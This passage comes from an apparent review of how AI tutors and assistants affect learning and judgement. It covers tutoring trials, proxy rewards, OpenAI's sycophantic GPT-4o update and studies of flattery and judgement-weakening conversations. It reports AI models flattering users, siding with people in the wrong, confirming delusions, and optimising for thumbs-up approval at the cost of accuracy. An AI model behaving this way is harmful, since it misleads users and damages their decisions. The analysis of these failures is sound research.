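Hardly any students relied on the tool, as Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, which makes these results less alarming. About 15% of students with access ever opened it, and about 40% of those used it in only one session. Only two instructors ended the term with it set to guide students towards an answer instead of giving one.

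The tool can't plausibly have lowered the average by 0.37 SD by affecting only the students who opened it. It would have had to lower those students' grades by 0.37 / 0.15, or about 2.5 SD, which would take a median student to the bottom 1% of the class. Access might have affected other students indirectly, for example if instructors with the tool changed how they taught.

Chance could also explain the difference, because students in a section share an instructor who decides how the course runs and often how it is marked. If instructors' average grades varied by 0.4 SD for reasons unrelated to AI, two random groups of 15 instructors could easily differ by up to 0.29 SD even if AI had no effect. Comparing sections of the same course removes some of this variation but leaves fewer instructors to compare. In *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026), the university's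 provost, who co-wrote the study, says, "We don't have clear findings from the study."

### Why the three trials disagree

| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Junior secondary pupils | Middle school pupils behind in mathematics | Undergraduates in many subjects |
| Randomised | 48 classes | 53 grades | 30 instructors |
| Comparison | Ordinary lessons | Remedial sessions, often with other software | Same or similar courses without the tool |
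| Use of the AI | About 15 hours | About 1.7 chats a week | About 15% ever used it |
| Outcome | Test by an outside company | District's standard test | Final course grade |
| Effect | +0.26 SD | +0.06 to 0.08 SD a year | −0.37 SD (−0.29 in all courses) |

Part of the disagreement may be due to chance. The Sierra Leone estimate is so imprecise that its difference from the Tennessee estimate isn't statistically significant (p ≈ 0.11 by a rough calculation). The Maryland result clearly differs in sign, but it is the hardest to attribute to the AI.

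The most likely real cause is how much tutoring took place. Pupils in Tennessee spent about 11 hours on the platform in the second year, not far below the 15 hours in Sierra Leone, but most of that time was practice without conversation. Pupils in Sierra Leone spent the lesson in conversation, starting from a prompt a teacher had written and sitting next to a partner. In Tennessee, pupils had to notice that they were stuck and decide to ask for help. Oreopoulos and Low observe that in the earlier trials with good results, someone other than the pupil had usually started the dialogue or a human was involved in it.

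*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) fits this explanation. Instructors designed the AI tools for their own classes instead of receiving a standard tool. Scores rose by 0.32 SD (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59), mostly on supervised pen-and-paper exams. The researchers relied on comparing each class with its own past results.

However, getting pupils to use a tutor may not be enough to raise their achievement. In the two trials in *Access is Not Enough* (2026), nearly half of the primary school pupils given an AI reading tutor to use on their own never used it, although they had time set aside for it. Adding a human to keep pupils engaged increased use by 1 to 4 minutes a week but did not raise achievement. Total use was still so low that this result is little evidence of what an hour a week would have done.

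The comparison groups also matter, because a tutor can add more where qualified teachers are scarce, as in much of Sierra Leone, than where most pupils already practise on adaptive software. No trial has yet varied these factors one at a time with the same tutor, so the explanation remains a plausible guess.

### Good answers, poor results for users

Developers often judge an assistant by testing the model alone. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such tests predict what happens when people use the assistant. The researchers gave 1,298 UK participants medical scenarios and asked what condition might be responsible and what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a GP. Some participants had help from one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they normally would.

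Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group, and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. Users often left out important symptoms and didn't always take up the models' correct suggestions.

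Bean and colleagues also replaced the people with simulated patients, but neither those conversations nor the models' scores on medical exam questions predicted the failures seen with people. Suh and colleagues similarly found that role-played users overstated how much an assistant had improved. A model that passes an ophthalmology exam may still be of little use to the LASIK patient if she doesn't know which symptoms to mention.

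### Why trials are hard to train on

Trials measure what the objective describes, but their results are hard to use as a reward because each person supplies only one number, and only after weeks. Macina and colleagues used 256 simulated dialogues for each step of training their tutor. With real pupils and a test eight weeks after each lesson, 100 training steps would require 25,600 pupils and, if each step had to wait for the results of the previous one, about 15 years.

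Comparing even two versions of a tutor requires many pupils. If one version is better by 0.1 SD, a trial needs about 1,600 pupils per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Randomising whole classes raises that number, though testing pupils beforehand can lower it. Pupils also drop out. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), a short trial of a science tutor in England, 31% of the 929 students did not take the final test. The share was higher in the control group (33%) than in the group with the tutor (28%), which makes the tutor's estimated benefit of 0.33 SD harder to trust.

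Trials are more useful for checking a proxy. Developers can train tutors on a measure that is easy to collect, such as a simulated student's test score or a judge model's marks, and run an occasional trial to find out whether tutors that score higher on it also teach people more.

### How to check a proxy

To check a proxy, researchers need several different AI tutors. They score each tutor on the proxy, assign students to the tutors at random, and test the students without AI some weeks later. They compare each tutor's average proxy score with its students' average test result.

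It is easy to compare the wrong averages. In this invented example, two tutors each teach both weaker and stronger pupils, and scores are out of 100.

| | Practice, tutor open | Quiz the same day, tutor closed | Exam six weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor A, weaker pupils | 80 | 45 | 40 |
| Tutor A, stronger pupils | 100 | 65 | 60 |
| Tutor B, weaker pupils | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Tutor B, stronger pupils | 70 | 70 | 70 |
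| **Tutor A, average** | **90** | **55** | **50** |
| **Tutor B, average** | **60** | **60** | **60** |

Tutor A supplies most of the steps, so its pupils do very well in practice. Among the pupils of either tutor, 20 more points in practice go with 20 more in the exam, because stronger pupils do better at both. But a reward has to compare tutors, and practice scores rank these two in the wrong order. Tutor A's pupils score 30 points higher than tutor B's in practice and 10 points lower in the exam, so training a tutor on practice scores would make it more like A and leave its pupils worse off.

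Quiz scores rank the tutors correctly but show only half of the real difference between them. They would make a better reward, and they are available the same day. They could also be used as an early measurement in a surrogate index.

Two tutors are too few to check a proxy convincingly, because a worthless proxy would rank them correctly half the time. With five, it would get the order right by chance only once in 120 tries. The tutors' effects also have to differ by more than the error in the trial, or the trial gives no reliable order to compare with the proxy's.

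In the trial by Bastani and colleagues, students scored higher with the hinting tutor than with the plain one, both in practice and on the exam. Practice scores were also far higher with either tutor than with none, but on the exam the plain tutor did harm and the hinting tutor had no detectable benefit. A developer who relied on practice scores would have chosen the better design but badly overestimated its benefit.

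Oreopoulos and Low describe another mismatch, from a companion experiment with over 6,000 middle-school pupils. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment, in which AI help after a mistake improved pupils' accuracy on the next question. The effects on a short test a week later were positive but small and imprecise. Next-question accuracy would be a tempting reward because it is available within a minute.

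*StudentBench* (2026) comes closest to the full design. It assigned students preparing for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school, to AI tutoring, human tutoring or no tutoring, and split the AI group among tutors built on different models. AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains. The tutors saw each student's mistakes on the first test but not the questions on the second, so they couldn't coach students on its answers. Separately, 51 expert human tutors made 2,028 comparisons of lesson plans written by AI models. Comparing the experts' ranking of the models with the gains of each model's students would test whether expert approval of a lesson plan is worth training on.

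### Limits of a validated proxy

Like a surrogate index, a proxy that passes such a check may still be unsafe to optimise. A tutor trained on the quiz may learn to drill pupils for it. The original trial couldn't have revealed this because neither of its tutors had been trained on the quiz, so developers need to test the newly trained tutor in a trial too.

A trial may also measure its outcome too early. In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months as they began using AI at different times. Homework scores rose by 18%, while scores on monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months. Scores on high-stakes entrance exams fell by 18% and 24%, but the full drop took about two years to appear. Students weren't assigned to AI at random, so something else could have changed when they started using it. If the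 delay is real, a tool could pass an eight-week trial and do most of its harm later.

A trial can also help explain why a tutor works if researchers keep the conversations and can match them to results. Google recorded 113,344 messages in Sierra Leone and found that 76% of the tutor's messages were guiding questions and 2% were direct solutions. These shares are an obvious candidate for a reward, but pupils shared devices in pairs, so researchers could not link the transcripts to individual test scores. Fan proposes linking people's usage records, with their consent, to tests they take without AI, and randomly varying whether the assistant gives answers, hints, feedback or an evaluation of their own attempt.

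AI tutors can change during a trial or soon after it. Google replaced the model behind its tutor six weeks into the Sierra Leone trial, and Khan Academy redesigned Khanmigo soon after the Tennessee trial ended. An estimate of how well one version teaches may therefore be out of date by the time it is published. Evidence that a quiz taken without the tutor predicts later exam results could stay useful for longer, because it concerns how people learn as well as how a particular model behaves.

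## Ratings, usage records, surveys and incidents from deployed systems

The tutoring trial in Sierra Leone enrolled 1,763 pupils, whereas about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in April 2025. Those users could rate its replies thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Companies that run such systems can also record how long people stay, what they click and what they ask next. These signals cost little to collect, arrive within seconds and come from people's real problems. But they don't show whether people think better afterwards, so they can't replace slow trials.

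### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with them too readily, and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. A few days later, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

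OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

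To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the main signal favours a frank reply over a flattering one by 0.10, and each of two changes shifts the total by 0.06 towards flattery. Either change alone leaves the frank reply ahead by 0.04, but both together put the flattering reply ahead by 0.02, so training pushes the model towards it. Neither of OpenAI's accounts reports a comparison with and without the thumbs signal, so how much that signal contributed is unknown.

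Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions, and an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small number of users and compares the results with those for the old one. The offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those required for a launch tracked sycophancy. The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies shown side by side, and usage, and people seemed to like the update. But training had just rewarded the model for getting thumbs-ups, so more thumbs-ups in the test were weak evidence that the update was better in other ways.

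The best warning came from OpenAI's own expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model. Some said the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although they were more worried about tone and style and didn't name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI weighed their unease against good figures and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use, including user feedback, that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

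OpenAI then promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B tests look good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to its testers' impressions, and weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. Measuring long-term satisfaction should help with advice people soon regret, but people can still be satisfied months later despite a problem, as some of the LASIK patients with new halos were.

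### Conversations that may weaken judgement

A company can also look for harm in the conversations themselves. Researchers from Anthropic and two other institutions did this with 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, in one week of December 2025. *Who's in Charge?* distinguishes three ways in which a conversation could weaken someone's own judgement:

- The assistant confirms a false belief or fails to challenge it.
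- The user lets the assistant decide what is right or wrong.
- The user hands over personal decisions or actions, such as what to write to a partner.

A small model first discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of the three. More than 95% of its ratings in a validation set were within one level of a human's. This test is lenient because a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

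Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the assistant confirmed delusions or made things up, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day at 100 million daily conversations. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and less than 1% of those about software development, which accounted for about 40% of use. An average over all conversations therefore understates how often these cases occur when people ask for personal advice.

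These ratings describe potential harm, and the researchers counted signs of actual harm separately. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief or acted on one, for example by ending a relationship. Most of them still held the belief when the conversation ended. In 0.018%, users showed signs of having acted against their own values. Some had sent messages the assistant drafted, then returned and said things such as "it wasn't me".

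The researchers also classified more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of harm, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it got a larger share of thumbs-ups than average. So did conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. But when users had apparently acted against their values, the share was well below average, probably because many of them had expressed regret. Ratings therefore seem to reflect harm only when users have noticed it. False beliefs are hard to notice for the people who hold them, so collecting more ratings of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem.

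Training doesn't have to amplify this bias. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to lead a model to take over a user's judgement, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each. They then used a preference model, a kind of reward model, to select among the replies. Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Stronger selection barely changed the share of replies that took over the user's judgement. So the preference model was better than raw thumbs data would suggest, but it didn't reliably discourage the behaviour.

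The figures also depend on what counts as harm. People often asked for verdicts and scripts, and letting someone else decide can be sensible, as when a patient trusts her surgeon. The study doesn't count the loss of a skill unless people need it to see the world accurately or to act on their values, so it would probably not count a pupil who forgets how to do fractions because Claude does them.

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain the increase. But as models make fewer obvious mistakes, people have fewer reasons to rate ordinary conversations, so potentially harmful ones could make up more of the sample without becoming more common.

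### What flattery does to ratings and judgement

Experiments can separate the effects of flattery from the traits of the people who seek it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how common flattery was by giving 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average.

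In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight turns. The AI endorsed what half of them had done and disapproved of what the other half had done. Compared with people who met disapproval, those who got the endorsement rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the replies 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to come back. In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in one of the Reddit conflicts and wrote to the other person. After a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after a flattering one.

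A warning or a change of tone would probably not prevent this. The effect on people's judgement was about the same when they believed a human had written the reply, or when the wording was cool and machine-like. People who thought the adviser was objective were affected more, and they often described flattering models as "objective" or "fair".

These experiments had no neutral adviser, so part of the gap may come from criticism making people more conciliatory rather than flattery making them less so. In the live experiment, nobody heard the other side of the conflict, so the researchers can't tell which group ended up with the more accurate view of who was to blame.

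*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral AI, which offered several perspectives without taking sides. In one experiment with 1,099 people, participants blamed the other person no more after a single conversation with a flattering AI than after one with the neutral AI. That fits the idea that criticism produced some of the earlier effect, although blame and willingness to apologise are different measures.

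Their main study followed 1,364 participants for three weeks, most of whom discussed personal matters with an assigned AI every other day. People with the flattering AI consistently found the conversations more helpful than people with the neutral one and felt better after them, so a company that averaged the session ratings would have seen a clear and lasting success. But by the end, they were no more aware of the limits of their own views and felt no better understood by other people. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7).

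In a separate experiment, 500 people talked briefly to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. People can apparently distinguish good advice from pleasant conversation to some extent, but a single rating doesn't show which of the two it reflects.

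### When a flattering adviser still helps

Flattery doesn't always outweigh the information that comes with it. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. People first said which way they were leaning. They then made their decision after chatting with an ordinary AI, an AI told to be more sycophantic, or no AI at all.

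The ordinary AI was biased towards each person's first idea, giving about five arguments for it for every three against. Chatting with it narrowed the gap between people with opposite leanings by 0.22 SD compared with no chat, although 82% of the 249 researchers who forecast the outcome had expected the gap to widen. On questions with a correct answer, accuracy rose by 0.12 SD.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and allow for it. If a chatbot nearly always supports a user's plan, the user can treat lukewarm support as a warning. This would also explain why extra sycophancy weakened the benefit, since people had no reason to expect it. Even with the extra sycophancy, the two groups ended up no further apart than people who had no chat.

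Users found the more sycophantic AI less useful and less enjoyable, which seems to contradict the preference for flattery in the other studies. But the AI it was compared with already flattered them, so the result may mean only that people like some flattery and get tired of more. The task also matters, since a person choosing between investments wants the facts, whereas someone who has quarrelled with her sister may also want to hear that she behaved well. When a question has no correct answer, a smaller gap between people's answers isn't necessarily an improvement. For example, a patient who hates her glasses and one who doesn't mind them have good reason to decide differently about eye surgery.

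*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) also compared extra flattery with a model's ordinary behaviour. The researchers gave one model different instructions and tested how often it agreed with users' stated opinions, and how accurate it was when a simulated user kept pressing it to change a factual answer. About 400 people then used it to discuss policy questions or get feedback on an email.

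| Instructions | Agreed with stated opinions | Accuracy under pressure | How people rated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 54.8% | 81.9% | Least respectful and least satisfying |
| None | 71.7% | 59.6% | Higher on both |
| Agree and validate | 89.5% | 8.7% | No significant difference from no instructions |

Participants rated the ordinary model higher than the most accurate one, and about the same as one that gave up nearly every correct answer under pressure. But they weren't discussing the factual questions used to test the models, so many may never have seen the model give in.

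The people who used the accurate version didn't detectably benefit from it. Their final emails were no better, and they changed their opinions about as often as the others did, though they were more likely to lose confidence in those opinions. With about 50 people per version in each task, the study would probably have missed an effect smaller than about half a standard deviation.

### Inferring satisfaction from behaviour

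Most people never press a rating button, so companies also try to infer satisfaction from their behavior. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) did this for AI overviews, the generated summaries above ordinary search results, in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, a study with the Chinese search company Baidu. They collected 6,589 searches from about 5,400 users of a commercial search engine, who had rated the overview from 1 to 5 in a pop-up. The records showed how long the overview was on screen, which results people looked at or opened, and what they searched for next.

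The same action can have opposite meanings. In ordinary search, spending more than 30 seconds on a page is a sign that the page was useful. With an overview above it, the user may have opened the page because the overview failed to answer her question, or because it made her curious about something else. Wang and colleagues therefore had a language model read the search, the overview and the pages involved, label each action as a good, bad or neutral sign, and then predict the rating. They trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward based partly on

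1 − |predicted rating − actual rating| / 4

so that predicting 4 when the user gave 5 earned 0.75. The rest of the reward depended on whether the model interpreted the most important actions as a stronger model had.

On new searches, the predictions had a correlation of 0.46 with people's ratings and were wrong by 1.1 points on average. They were better than those from any other method tested, but they explain only about a fifth of the variation in ratings. As with simulated outcomes, a system trained on these predictions could learn to exploit any consistent error in them.

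More worryingly, automatic scores for faithfulness, which is how well an overview's sources support its statements, had correlations of only about 0.03 to 0.08 with user satisfaction. The better scores for relevance to the question reached about 0.3. The weak correlation may be partly because faithfulness scores are unreliable, or because nearly all the overviews were faithful, which would leave little variation to detect. But most users also had no easy way to tell whether a statement was supported, so their ratings probably didn't depend on it much.

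Wang and colleagues suggest using predicted satisfaction as a reward for training AI overviews, but they didn't measure what users had learned. Suppose one overview tells the LASIK patient that halos always disappear within a month, and she closes the page, relieved. Another tells her that they sometimes last much longer, so she opens two articles and searches again. A crude measure of satisfaction would count the first overview as the success. A better one might treat her extra reading as a sign of interest, but even a perfect one would predict only her rating, and she might well give the falsely reassuring overview a 5.

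### People's own estimates of the benefit

Companies and researchers can also ask people directly whether an AI helped. *Reasoning About Reasoning* (Mothilal, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 258 papers on language models from CHI, the main conference for research on how people use computers. It found that reasoning often wasn't the main thing a study evaluated, and that researchers who did assess it often relied on how useful it seemed to users.

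The benefits people report sometimes match the benefits researchers measure. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who chatted with the ordinary AI felt more confident in their decisions than people who had no chat, and they were also more accurate where there was a correct answer. But in a study by Jones and colleagues, unsure participants became far more confident without becoming more accurate, and in one by Buçinca and colleagues, some participants felt they had learned more from a policy when they had not.

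Self-reports are the best source on whether people felt rushed, confused or talked down to. They are less reliable on whether the AI helped, because a user would have to compare her decision with the one she would have made without the AI, which she has never seen.

Surveys also miss people who don't answer. If half of users benefited, and those who did were twice as likely to reply, two-thirds of the replies would report a benefit. A survey could avoid some of these problems by asking questions that have right answers. Researchers who study patient decision aids ask what patients know about the treatment, and a chatbot company could ask users the same thing a week after a conversation about surgery.

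### What usage records leave out

Even honest ratings and complete records would leave gaps, partly because people choose when to use an assistant, so its users differ from everyone else. *Who's in Charge?* found signs of harm more often among people who were in distress or heavily dependent on Claude. The dependence may have made them easier to mislead, or the same troubles may have caused both the dependence and the harm. Experiments can examine when people choose to use AI. Conlon and Schwardmann asked people whether they wanted AI help with each decision, and found no sign that they wanted it most where it did least to moderate their initial leaning. But volunteers in a paid experiment may be quite unlike people who turn to a chatbot in a crisis.

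The record also usually ends with the conversation. Anthropic's researchers analyzed each conversation separately, so they could detect regret only if the user returned to the same one and expressed it. They therefore regard their figures for actual harm as a likely lower bound. A patient who has surgery on bad advice, for example, has little reason to reopen the chat a year later.

Finally, records don't show what would have happened otherwise. Someone who sends a cold message that Claude drafted might have sent a worse one without it. A/B tests partly solve this by comparing similar groups of users. OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update mainly measured approval. Anthropic's study examined something much closer to harm but had no comparison group.

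A company could run a classifier like Anthropic's on both versions in an A/B test. If severe reality distortion occurs in 0.076% of conversations, about 31,000 conversations per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, assuming the classifier makes no mistakes and the conversations are independent. A large chatbot has that many conversations within minutes. But everyone in such a test uses a chatbot, so finding out whether people would reason better without one requires a group that doesn't use one.
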